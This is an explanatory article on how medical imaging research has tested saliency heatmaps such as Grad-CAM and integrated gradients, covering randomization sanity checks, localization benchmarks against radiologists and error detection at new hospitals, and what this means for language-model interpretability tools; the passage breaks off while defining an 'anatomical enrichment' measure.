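# What medical imaging's experience with saliency maps teaches interpretability for language models

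## How heatmaps explain an image model, and what their counterparts are in a language model

A saliency map, or heatmap, shows how much each part of a model's input supposedly matters to its output. In medical imaging, the input is usually a scan and the output a diagnosis. A program might flag fluid around the lung on a chest X-ray and color red the area that supposedly led to that finding. Heatmaps belong to interpretability, the study of how trained models arrive at their outputs. Researchers who work on language models, the systems behind chatbots, have since developed their own interpretability tools. Medical imaging researchers have had about a decade to find out where heatmaps fail, often on cases where specialists can say what the right answer was. Their findings are a useful guide to what could go wrong with the newer tools.

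A neural network that reads X-rays contains millions of learned numbers, called weights, and none of them corresponds to a rule that a doctor could check. Developers therefore show a heatmap beside each prediction, assuming that a reader will notice when the model relies on the wrong part of the image (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026, *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*). For *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026) interviewed 11 radiologists in Thailand who use chest X-ray software daily, and one described a similar use: "If it flags something I didn't see, I'll recheck that spot."

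The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes software for cancer diagnosis as high-risk and requires it to be transparent enough for users to interpret its output. Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues (2026) warn in *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* that explanations could become a "checkbox" feature without proper validation.

How common heatmaps are depends on which studies a review counts. Fotopoulos and colleagues gathered 371 cancer-imaging studies that set out to explain their models. Of these, 305 applied an explanation method after training the model, and 163 of those used visual maps. Explanation methods of any kind are less common in reviews that also include studies that didn't set out to explain their models. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* lists one in only 40 of 213 studies, and *A scoping review of AI in the classification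 of oral cancer* lists one in 47 of 127 studies that used photographs of the mouth.

Commercial products often give no explanation. McNamara, Yi and Lotter (2024), in *The clinician-AI interface*, examined 104 image-reading products that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared between January 2016 and October 2023. About 59% were triage devices, which move urgent scans up the queue and put no marks on the image. When a product did offer an explanation, it was nearly always a box or heatmap showing a location. Counting all of these as saliency maps would probably overstate their use, since a box may simply be the output of a program trained to find lesions.

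### The class score and its gradient

To a computer, an X-ray is a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. An image classifier passes these numbers through successive layers of arithmetic to produce a number, called the class score, for each possible label. The chest X-ray models that Chapagai and colleagues trained compute 14 scores per image, one for each finding. A last step converts the scores into probabilities, with higher scores giving higher probabilities. Training adjusts the weights used in this arithmetic until the scores agree with the labels on a large set of example images, so whatever the model has learned is in the weights.

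Most heatmap methods start from the gradient, which is how much the class score changes relative to a small change in an input. If brightening one pixel by 0.01 raises the score by 0.03, the gradient for that pixel is about 3. Software can compute the gradient for every pixel at once by working backwards through the network from the score. The simplest saliency map colours each pixel by the size of its gradient.

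The gradient describes a linear model exactly. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) gives the example f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, whose gradient is the model's weights, (w₁, w₂). A deep network is not linear, so its gradient is accurate only near the image where it is computed. Even in a linear model, the gradient measures how the score would respond if a pixel changed, not what the pixel contributes now. If x₁ is zero and w₁ is 5, the gradient for x₁ is 5, although x₁ adds nothing to the score.

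Attribution methods try to measure the contribution itself. The term covers any method that divides credit for an output among parts of the input or the model.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM is the most common heatmap method in the medical literature. It accounts for 36 of the 76 uses of an explanation method listed in *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, for example. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed it because maps made from pixel gradients barely distinguished one object from another. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the maps for "cat" and "dog" were nearly identical.

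To fix this, they took the gradient at a later stage of the network. The classifiers are convolutional networks, whose layers slide small filters across the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid that shows how strongly one learned pattern appears at each place. The last convolutional layer responds to fairly complex patterns, such as parts of objects, and preserves roughly where they are. Many networks discard position after that layer.

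Grad-CAM combines these last feature maps in two steps. Write y for the class score, before its conversion into a probability, and Aₖ for the k-th feature map, which has Z cells. The weight of each map is the average of the gradient over its cells:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

The heatmap is the weighted sum of the maps, with negative values set to zero (an operation known as ReLU):

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ)

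A case with two feature maps of 2×2 cells is small enough to work by hand. The numbers below are invented.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map A₁ | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient of the score for A₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Feature map A₂ | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient of the score for A₂ | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted sum, 1 × A₁ − 0.5 × A₂ | 4 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
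| Heatmap | 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The gradients for A₁ average (1 + 0 + 1 + 2)/4 = 1, so α₁ is 1. Those for A₂ average −0.5, so more of the second pattern would, on the whole, lower the score. The fifth row is the sum of the maps after each is multiplied by its weight. Setting the negative values in that row to zero gives the heatmap, which would show a bright spot at the top left, a faint one at the top right, and nothing below.

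This process loses two kinds of information. Averaging the gradient discards its position, so the map no longer shows that the score was most sensitive to A₁ at the bottom right. Dropping the negative values makes the bottom right cell, which counted against the diagnosis, look the same as a cell that had no bearing on it. Selvaraju and colleagues dropped these values because they probably belong to other objects in the picture, and found that the maps located objects less well without this step. That is reasonable for pictures of cats and dogs, but less obviously right for an X-ray, where a doctor may well want to know what counted against a finding.

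The heatmap is also coarse. For the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, it has 14×14 cells, so each cell covers 16×16 pixels of an image 224 pixels wide. The smooth blobs on published heatmaps come from interpolation between the cells. But the method works on an existing convolutional network without retraining or redesign, and it needs little compute, only one forward pass and part of a backward pass per image. This convenience must account for much of its popularity.

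One common type of network computes its class score by averaging each feature map over the whole image and adding up the averages with learned weights. Suppose that the two maps above belonged to such a network, with weights 1 and −0.5. Both maps have an average of 1.5, so the score would be 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75. The four cells of the weighted sum also average 0.75, because adding first and averaging afterwards gives the same result as the reverse. As Chapagai and colleagues point out, the Grad-CAM map in such a network (before negative values are removed) is an exact rearrangement of the class score, spread over the image, so it gives a doctor no independent evidence about the decision.

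### Integrated gradients

The plain gradient can also fail in the opposite way, by assigning no importance to an input that affected the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a function of one variable, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though x is the only input and raising it from 0 to 2 changes the output from 0 to 1.

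Their method, integrated gradients, compares the input x with a baseline input x′ that represents the absence of anything to see. For images this can be a completely black picture, and for text a vector of zeros. The attribution to the i-th input is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

where F is the model's output and t runs from 0 to 1. In effect, the method fades the picture in from black, averages each pixel's gradient over all the stages, and multiplies the average by how far the pixel has travelled. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations are enough. In the example, the path from 0 to 2 has a gradient of 1 over its first half and 0 over its second. The average is 0.5, the distance is 2, and the attribution comes to 1, which is the whole change in the output. This holds generally: the attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′).

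The choice of baseline affects the attributions. Against a black baseline, a black pixel gets an attribution of zero no matter how the model uses it, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. This can matter in practice, since a collapsed lung leaves a pocket of air that looks dark on an X-ray.

A correct total does not prove that a method has divided it correctly among the inputs. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients assigns the entire output to x₁. Another method, from game theory, gives half to each input, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that a preference for one or the other is "somewhat subjective". Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that infinitely many divisions would fit, because there is a single prediction but a separate unknown for every pixel. Researchers narrow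 the choice by setting axioms that a good method should satisfy.

If a heatmap highlights the background of a photograph, the model may have used the background, or the method may be wrong about the model. Sundararajan and colleagues relied on axioms because they could not think of an experiment that reliably told these two cases apart. Much of the later research on heatmaps tries to find one.

### The same parts in a language model

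A language model reads text and computes what is likely to come next. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how these vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to every vector. One part of each layer, called attention, brings in information from earlier tokens, and another part processes each token separately. A token's vector at a given layer is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary.

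Most heatmap terms also apply to language models. If the text is "Rome is in", the score for "Italy" corresponds to the class score, and software can compute its gradient with respect to the vector for "Rome". But a word can't change slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. A small change to the vector for "Rome" usually produces a vector that matches no word. Nearly all the vectors on the path that integrated gradients follows from the vector of zeros also match no word.

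An activation, which may contain thousands of numbers, can be seen as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Many researchers suspect that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space, an idea known as the linear representation hypothesis. In the classic example, subtracting the word vector for Spain from the one for Madrid and adding the one for France gives a vector close to the one for Paris. The difference between Madrid and Spain behaves like a direction for "capital of". To measure how much of a concept an activation contains, one multiplies each number in the activation by the matching number in the direction and adds the products. For example, with the direction (0.6, 0.8), the activation (3, 1) scores 2.6 and the activation (−2, 1) scores −0.4.

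Four families of methods build on these parts. Token attribution, the closest counterpart of the heatmap, scores each token of the prompt to show which words drove an output. Researchers use probes, small classifiers trained on activations, to show that a model represents some property of the text, such as whether its tone is positive. They use sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, to show which concepts are present without a list drawn up in advance. Activation patching is meant to show which activations an output depends on. Copying the right activation from a run on "Paris is in" into a run on "Rome is in" changes the prediction from "Italy" to "France".

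A heatmap marks a place in the input, and only token attribution does quite the same for a language model. A red patch over the lower lung doesn't show whether the network responded to diseased tissue or to a tube that happens to lie there. Probes and sparse autoencoders are meant to identify what the model has picked up, and activation patching is meant to show that it affects the output.

This departure from heatmaps was partly deliberate. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, recount that around 2020 machine learning was mostly about image classification and interpretability research mostly about saliency. Chris Olah, who was then studying the internal circuits of image networks with other researchers at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish that work from saliency methods, which faced growing scepticism. This work moved on to language models in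 2021. Its researchers therefore intended to improve on heatmaps from the start, but that intention is not evidence that the newer methods succeed.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes, and plausible if it looks right to a person. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses an imaginary program to show how far the two can diverge. The program highlights words in a text to explain a model's answers, but it picks random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and make better decisions as a result, even though the highlighting reveals nothing about how the model reached its answers.

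Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement cannot establish whether an explanation is faithful, since people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Medical studies often rely on such judgement. In the review by Fotopoulos and colleagues, 104 of the 193 studies that validated their explanations did so by asking experts or users, and only 10 used quantitative metrics. An expert's approval shows that a heatmap is plausible, but not that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg add that perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable, because every explanation simplifies, and that researchers should ask how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs.

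It therefore makes sense to ask three separate questions about any explanation method, whether it colours an X-ray or labels a direction inside a language model. Does the explanation depend on what the model learned? Does it reveal a shortcut nobody suspected? Does it help the person reading it?

An explanation of a model should at least depend on what the model has learned. Adebayo and colleagues imagine a model trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If its explanations look the same as those of a properly trained model, they cannot reveal anything about the relation between a scan and its diagnosis. Passing this test proves little, because a picture of random noise computed from the model's weights would also change whenever the weights did.

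A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task, such as a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray. Someone who already suspects the tag can check whether the heatmap highlights it, or cover the tag and run the model again. Shortcuts that nobody has thought of are much harder to discover, and an explanation would be most useful for finding these.

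An explanation can help its reader even when the method behind it is unfaithful, as the highlighted commas show. Early evidence that heatmaps help people was encouraging. Selvaraju and colleagues reported that untrained people could use them to tell a stronger network from a weaker one when both had made the same predictions. The heatmaps in that experiment combined Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation, a variant of the pixel gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network. The evidence from doctors is more mixed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Heatmaps and other attribution methods tended to improve clinicians' opinion of the software, but their effect on clinicians' decisions was less clear.

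## Whether heatmaps change when the model's learned weights are erased

Adebayo and colleagues took a network trained to estimate a child's age from a bone X-ray and used guided backpropagation to make a heatmap of its output. They then replaced every weight with a random number, which erased everything the network had learned, and made the heatmap again. The two heatmaps were virtually indistinguishable. A developer using this heatmap to find mistakes in the network would have seen virtually the same picture whether or not the network worked.

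The best-known randomization tests check whether a heatmap changes when the model's weights are randomized or the model is trained on random labels. Some widely used heatmap methods failed these tests. Researchers have argued ever since about how much a failure means, and passing means less than its frequent mention in papers suggests.

### How the tests work

In cascading randomization, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of the layer nearest the output with small random numbers and computed a new heatmap, then did the same to each lower layer in turn until no learned weights remained. Their largest experiment used Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet's photographs of objects, and erasing its weights took 17 steps. They also randomized one layer at a time, leaving the others as trained, to see which layers a heatmap depends on. They repeated the procedure on smaller networks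 trained on tiny pictures of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or clothing.

Another test still trains the network, but on meaningless labels. The researchers shuffled the labels of the digit and clothing pictures and trained new networks until they reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled labels. The networks could only do this by memorising the label for each picture, and they did no better than guessing on new pictures.

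Both tests need a measure of how much two heatmaps differ. Spearman's rank correlation sorts the pixels of each map by score and compares the two orders. It is 1 if the orders agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. Adebayo and colleagues calculated it once with the original scores and once with their absolute values, which count −5 the same as 5.

They also used the structural similarity index, or SSIM, which compares two images patch by patch:

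SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c)/(μ₁² + μ₂² + c) × (2σ₁₂ + d)/(σ₁² + σ₂² + d)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average values of the two patches, σ₁² and σ₂² their variances, and σ₁₂ their covariance, which is high when both patches are bright in the same places. The small constants c and d prevent division by zero. Identical patches score 1. As a check, the researchers compared gradient maps with pure noise, and the rank correlations and SSIM were within 0.001 of zero.

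### Which methods passed

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, because their maps stayed the same however many layers the researchers erased. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map to get finer detail. In the experiment by Selvaraju and colleagues, its heatmaps had helped untrained people pick the stronger of two networks.

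Shuffling the labels gave similar results. Gradient maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps broke up into more disconnected patches. Guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still gave positive scores to most of the digit, so they would have looked reasonable to anyone who didn't know the labels were random.

Grad-CAM did better on some measures than on others. On the ImageNet photographs, its SSIM under randomization stayed high, close to that of the two methods that failed. The SSIM formula may explain why. If both patches are nearly flat, their variances and covariance are close to zero, so the second factor is close to 1 whatever the patches show. Adebayo and colleagues used patches five pixels wide, and a Grad-CAM map enlarged from a coarse grid hardly varies over that distance.

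Guided backpropagation maps look much like the output of an edge detector, a standard image filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector needs no training and uses no information from any network. To see how a heatmap could resemble one, Adebayo and colleagues analysed a very small network that slides a single 3×3 filter over the picture, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at each pixel then depends only on which of the nine surrounding results are above zero. This pattern is the same throughout an area of uniform brightness, so the gradient is too. The pattern changes at an edge, so the edge shows up in the map even if the filter's weights are random.

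This is especially dangerous in medicine, because the edges in a scan are often the outlines of organs and lesions. A doctor who sees a tumour outlined in a heatmap may take that as evidence that the network recognised it.

### Why some maps only seem unchanged

Integrated gradients and a simpler method, which multiplies each pixel by its gradient, gave mixed results. After several steps of randomization, their maps still showed the outline of a bird, and their rank correlation with the original maps stayed high when computed on absolute values. When the signs were kept, the correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

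A linear model with two pixels and invented weights shows how this can happen. Its score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the input is (10, 0.1), a bright pixel and a dark one.

| | Bright pixel | Dark pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 10 | 0.1 |
| Trained weight (the gradient) | 2 | 3 |
| Input × trained weight | 20 | 0.3 |
| Random weight | −4 | −1 |
| Input × random weight | −40 | −0.1 |

The random weights turn both products negative, so the bright pixel now counts against the output, but its score is still by far the larger in absolute value. The dark pixel's score would be larger only if its weight were more than 100 times the size of the bright pixel's, which happens in about 0.6% of cases if both weights come from the same normal distribution centred on zero. The plain gradient isn't multiplied by pixel brightness, so its ranking changes more easily. In the table, the dark pixel has the larger gradient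 before randomization and the smaller one afterwards.

A heatmap that colours pixels by the size of these products is therefore largely a picture of the input. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) confirmed in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* that multiplying by the input carries the input's structure into the map. They also ran the tests on text classifiers and found that the conclusions for images do not transfer directly, so how well a method does on photographs is a poor guide to how well it will do on a language model.

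Adebayo and colleagues first published their results in a shorter workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), which ignored the signs of the pixel scores. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of integrated gradients, objected in a note on that paper that nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST picture are black. These pixels all score zero against a black baseline, and that alone pushes the correlation towards 1. When they left the black pixels out, the correlation fell to about 0.4 once the output layer was random. They got almost the same figure, 0.42, by multiplying a picture by two sets of random numbers and comparing the results. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero even with the black pixels included.

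Sundararajan and Taly added that they had not shown integrated gradients to be trustworthy, only that the workshop paper had not shown them to be untrustworthy. The later paper largely settles the matter by reporting both signed and unsigned correlations. The scores depend on the weights, but the heatmap usually drawn from them mostly doesn't, and the heatmap is what matters to a doctor. Displaying positive and negative scores in different colours would help.

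A small change to the method can also reverse the test result. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) got a method based on the same product of pixel and gradient to pass by calculating that product for every label, not just the predicted one, and blanking out pixels that don't affect the choice between labels.

### Eight methods on chest X-rays

In *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2021) tested eight methods on two public sets of chest X-rays, one with 10,675 images labelled for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and the other with 14,863 images labelled for pneumonia. They checked whether each method's maps located the disease, whether the maps changed when the network's weights were randomized, whether they stayed the same for a second trained network of the same design, and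 whether they stayed the same for one of a different design. All eight methods failed at least one of these four tests.

To test whether heatmaps locate disease, Arun and colleagues compared them with the areas marked as diseased in the datasets. They scored each method by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when the brightest pixels cover the marked area and little else. Their baseline was the average of all the marked areas in the training and validation images, a single mask used for every patient. Only XRAI beat this baseline, scoring 0.224 against 0.142 on pneumothorax and 0.519 against 0.465 on pneumonia. XRAI divides the image into regions and selects those with the highest integrated-gradients attributions. Networks trained specifically to mark the disease did much better than XRAI on pneumothorax (0.404) and somewhat better on pneumonia (0.596). Arun and colleagues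 recommend using such networks to locate disease.

The randomization test needed a pass mark, since no map stays exactly the same. For each method, Arun and colleagues set it at the average SSIM of 50 random pairs of heatmaps from the trained network. A method passed if erasing all the weights changed a patient's heatmap more than switching to another patient's X-ray would. The table gives the average SSIM between the original heatmap and the one from the fully randomized network, with the pass mark in brackets. SmoothGrad, which appears in two rows, averages the maps for many noisy copies of the image.

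| Method | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.250 (0.239), fail | 0.173 (0.200), pass |
| SmoothGrad | 0.565 (0.314), fail | 0.253 (0.315), pass |
| Integrated gradients | 0.306 (0.239), fail | 0.230 (0.212), fail |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.567 (0.501), fail | 0.324 (0.600), pass |
| XRAI | 0.814 (0.631), fail | 0.723 (0.646), fail |
| Grad-CAM | 0.430 (0.435), pass | 0.369 (0.542), pass |
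| Guided backpropagation | 0.355 (0.359), pass | 0.234 (0.299), pass |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.409 (0.627), pass | 0.494 (0.564), pass |

XRAI was the best method at locating disease, but it failed the weight-erasure test on both datasets, and by a wide margin on pneumothorax. Both results are probably due to the way it divides the image into regions. The regions follow structures in the X-ray, which helps the heatmap match the outline of a diseased area, but they come from the image and stay the same when the weights are erased. Good agreement with a radiologist's markings therefore doesn't prove that a heatmap reflects what the network learned.

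Guided backpropagation's passes contradict the earlier result, mostly because the two studies used different thresholds. Adebayo and colleagues looked for any change in the heatmaps and found none. Arun and colleagues compared the change with the difference between patients, and chest X-rays of different patients look broadly alike, so a small change could be enough to pass. On pneumothorax, guided backpropagation fell below the threshold by only 0.004, and on both datasets it passed only at the last step, when the bottom layer was randomized. Grad-CAM passed on pneumothorax by 0.005, and the plain gradient failed by 0.011. These three results are weak evidence, since the standard deviations in the same table range from 0.046 to 0.106.

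The test is also easier for methods whose maps look similar across patients, and would be easiest for one that drew nearly the same map for everyone. Guided Grad-CAM passed on pneumothorax with a similarity of 0.409 to its original maps, while the gradient failed with 0.250. Guided Grad-CAM's maps for different patients already resemble each other closely, at 0.627, so it could keep much more of its original map and still pass.

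The result can also depend on the measure. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020), a short earlier study by the same group on the same pneumonia dataset, used rank correlation and overlap with the marked areas. Grad-CAM changed a great deal under randomization, as it did in the later study, but the plain gradient barely changed, although it passed on these X-rays when measured by SSIM.

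For the two remaining criteria, Arun and colleagues compared heatmaps from separately trained networks. When the networks had the same design, XRAI's maps were the most similar, with an SSIM of 0.643 for pneumothorax and 0.836 for pneumonia, and SmoothGrad's were the least similar, at 0.176 and 0.270. When the designs differed, XRAI's maps were again the most similar, at 0.487 and 0.754, but on pneumothorax no method reached the minimum of 0.5 that the researchers had set.

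These criteria can favor methods that fail the randomization test. An edge detector would score a perfect 1 on both because it ignores the network, and XRAI's consistency may have a similar cause. Low consistency is also hard to interpret. Sigut, Fumero and colleagues (2023), in *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, point out that two networks can reach the same accuracy by relying on different parts of an image, so faithful heatmaps for them should differ.

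### Objections to the tests

A heatmap method can produce matching maps for a trained network and a random one even when nothing is wrong with the method. If a picture contains only a digit on a black background, the trained network's heatmap should mark the digit, but the random network's may well mark it too, because even random filters respond to strokes and not to empty space. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that this problem affects the results on MNIST and possibly those on ImageNet, where most photographs show one object in the centre.

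They therefore built tasks in which they knew what the map should show. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the correct label depended only on the espresso. Guided backpropagation highlighted both objects when the network's weights were random, but only the espresso when the network was trained. Plain gradients did the same, so the test gave no reason to prefer one method to the other.

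Yona and Greenfeld judged these maps by eye, but their result still refutes the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on what a network has learned. Their argument is weaker as a defence of the method in radiology. Disease often takes up a small part of an X-ray, so a correct map should look very different from one that traces every rib, and it is harder to excuse the trained and random networks for producing matching maps.

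*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) criticizes how these tests measure change between heatmaps. If two maps consist of unrelated noise, their covariance is zero, and the second factor of the SSIM formula shrinks to d/(σ₁² + σ₂² + d), which is close to zero. The tests count low similarity as a good result, so noise scores very well. Gradients in deep networks are known to be noisy, so some of their success in these tests may come from the noise rather than from information about the model.

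Their other objection is that erasing weights from the top down leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. Until the last steps, the lower layers still work as trained, responding strongly to a face and weakly to the lawn behind it. The arithmetic of the two-pixel example applies here too. If one activation is ten times as large as another, random weights of the kind described above will give the smaller one the larger contribution, ignoring signs, only about 6% of the time. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer in such a network, its output scores stayed strongly correlated with the original ones. A faithful heatmap should then stay similar too, but the test would count this against it.

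Binder and colleagues backed this up by covering the 30 highest-scoring patches of each photograph with blurred copies, one after another, and tracking how quickly the network's score for its prediction fell. Covering the patches chosen by guided backpropagation lowered the score faster than covering those chosen by plain gradients or integrated gradients, the reverse of the methods' order in the randomization tests. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that this test has its own weakness, since a partly blurred photograph is unlike anything in the network's training data.

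They still accept that a heatmap should change when the model does, but suggest using randomization tests only to establish whether there is an effect, not to rank the methods that pass. *Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023) proposes two versions meant to repair the test. One averages out the noise, and the other replaces similarity measures with a check of how much more complex a heatmap becomes when all the weights are random. Because the second version randomizes the whole network at once, it also avoids the problem of lower layers that still work.

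The glaucoma study by Sigut and colleagues shows how much the choice of comparison matters. They trained 20 networks on photographs of the back of the eye and tested nine heatmap methods. They divided each image into six sectors of the optic disc plus the background, and compared how much of each map's brightest area fell in each part, rather than comparing pixels. By this measure, all nine methods passed weight randomization, including guided backpropagation, with correlations of at most about 0.25. But after training with randomized labels, guided backpropagation reached correlations as high as 0.75. The researchers dropped it, along with a variant of Grad-CAM called Score-CAM.

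A method can also fail in its last stage, when it reduces its calculation to a picture. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares the routes by which a method passes credit back through the network, before the method adds up the credit for each pixel. These routes differed between trained and randomized networks even where the heatmaps looked alike.

### What a pass or a failure justifies

If a heatmap method fails this test, its maps would look much the same had the network learned nothing, so nobody should use them to check what the network learned. This conclusion applies only to the network, type of image and measure tested. Before rejecting the method for all purposes, researchers should repeat the test with positive and negative scores kept distinct, without pixels that score zero in every network, and on images where the right map would differ from an outline of everything in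 view. Guided backpropagation does better under some of these conditions, but it shouldn't be relied on in a clinic because it fails on ordinary images. Doctors may be slow to notice the problem, since Arun and colleagues cite a study in which eye specialists rated guided backpropagation's maps highly.

Passing this test shows only that the weights affect the map in some way. It does not show that the network used the highlighted area, or that a method with a lower similarity score is better than one with a higher score. Grad-CAM has passed most consistently, on photographs, chest X-rays and eye images, though only marginally for pneumothorax. Chapagai and colleagues also found that it passed in November 2026, with correlations of 0.030 and −0.125 for their two networks after they randomized only the final layer, but the maps still did not indicate when the networks were wrong.

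Recent work tends to use randomized networks as a control, which suits them better than validating heatmap methods in general. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026) examines whether heatmaps for mammograms work less well on dense breast tissue. The study repeats its measurements on networks with random weights and on a simple filter that marks small bright spots without a classifier. If the gap between dense and other breasts also appears in these controls, it may have more to do with the images than with what the classifier learned. Researchers have also applied this kind of control to sparse autoencoders in language models.

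## Whether heatmaps mark the disease and warn of a wrong diagnosis

A heatmap that changes when the model's weights change may still be of little use to a doctor, who wants it to show where the disease is and to look wrong when the diagnosis is wrong. On chest X-rays, heatmaps locate disease less accurately than radiologists do. A large test published in November 2026 also found that combining heatmaps with the model's confidence was almost no better for detecting errors than using the confidence alone.

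### Seven methods against radiologists

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven heatmap methods with radiologists on X-rays from Stanford Hospital. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lung, as a reference. Three others independently outlined the same findings to show how closely two groups of experts agree. The researchers measured overlap, which is the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. They also measured how often a heatmap's brightest pixel, or the single point a radiologist chose, fell inside the reference outline, which is called the hit rate.

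Grad-CAM generally located findings better than the other six methods, but all seven did significantly worse than the radiologists. The gap was widest for findings that were small or had complicated shapes, as expected with such a coarse map. The maps could also miss findings that the network detected well. The network recognised pacemakers, tubes and other devices very reliably, but the brightest pixel of the Grad-CAM map lay on the device only about 36% of the time.

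Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that their scores can't distinguish a faulty heatmap from a network that relied on the wrong part of the image. A developer who trusts a faulty heatmap may therefore reject a sound network. The same difficulty led Sundararajan and colleagues to rely on axioms.

Part of any localization score also comes from some diseases nearly always appearing in the same place. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, drew a box around the brightest area of each heatmap, then moved the box elsewhere without changing its size. If the moved box does as well as the original, the heatmap's position has contributed nothing to the score. For an enlarged heart, the moved box on one set of maps met the lenient standard of 10% overlap every time, because the heart is always near the middle. Grad-CAM and its forerunner, class activation mapping,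 beat the moved box on two to four of the other seven findings in that dataset. Arun and colleagues had earlier found much the same using a single fixed mask, which only one of the eight methods they tested could beat.

Radiologists' results show that the task is possible. On the Stanford X-rays, they beat the moved box on four to seven of the seven or eight findings that could be tested, while the two heatmap methods beat it on two or three. The range for radiologists is wide because their result depends on how Qiu drew the boxes and on which group of radiologists served as the reference.

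### Heatmaps as a warning at a new hospital

Chapagai and colleagues tested whether a heatmap can reveal that a particular prediction is wrong, especially after a model moves to a new hospital. They trained a convolutional network, DenseNet-121, and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. They tested both models on X-rays from new NIH patients, from Stanford, and from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each model made 303,768 decisions, counting one per X-ray for every finding with a label.

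The models made plenty of errors to detect. Between 47% and 66% of the findings they flagged were false alarms, depending on the model and the site. Some of the false alarms at NIH were probably real findings, since the labels there came from automatic searches of written reports. At Stanford, DenseNet-121's sensitivity to edema, or fluid in the lungs, dropped from 42% to under 1%. It still ranked patients fairly well, but the researchers had used NIH patients to set its cut-off for flagging edema, and that cut-off didn't work at Stanford.

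The heatmaps often pointed to the wrong place. On 520 findings at Stanford that radiologists had also located, Grad-CAM's hit rate was 0.575 for DenseNet-121 and 0.381 for ViT-B/16, against 0.888 for the radiologists. DenseNet-121's hit rate also varied widely between findings. It was 0.053 for thickening of the lung's lining in Hanoi and 0.964 for enlarged hearts at NIH, though Qiu's moved boxes make the higher figure less impressive.

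To use heatmaps as an automatic warning, Chapagai and colleagues reduced each one to a number that they call anatomical enrichment:

E = (share of the heatmap's total that falls on the chest) / (share of the image that the chest covers)

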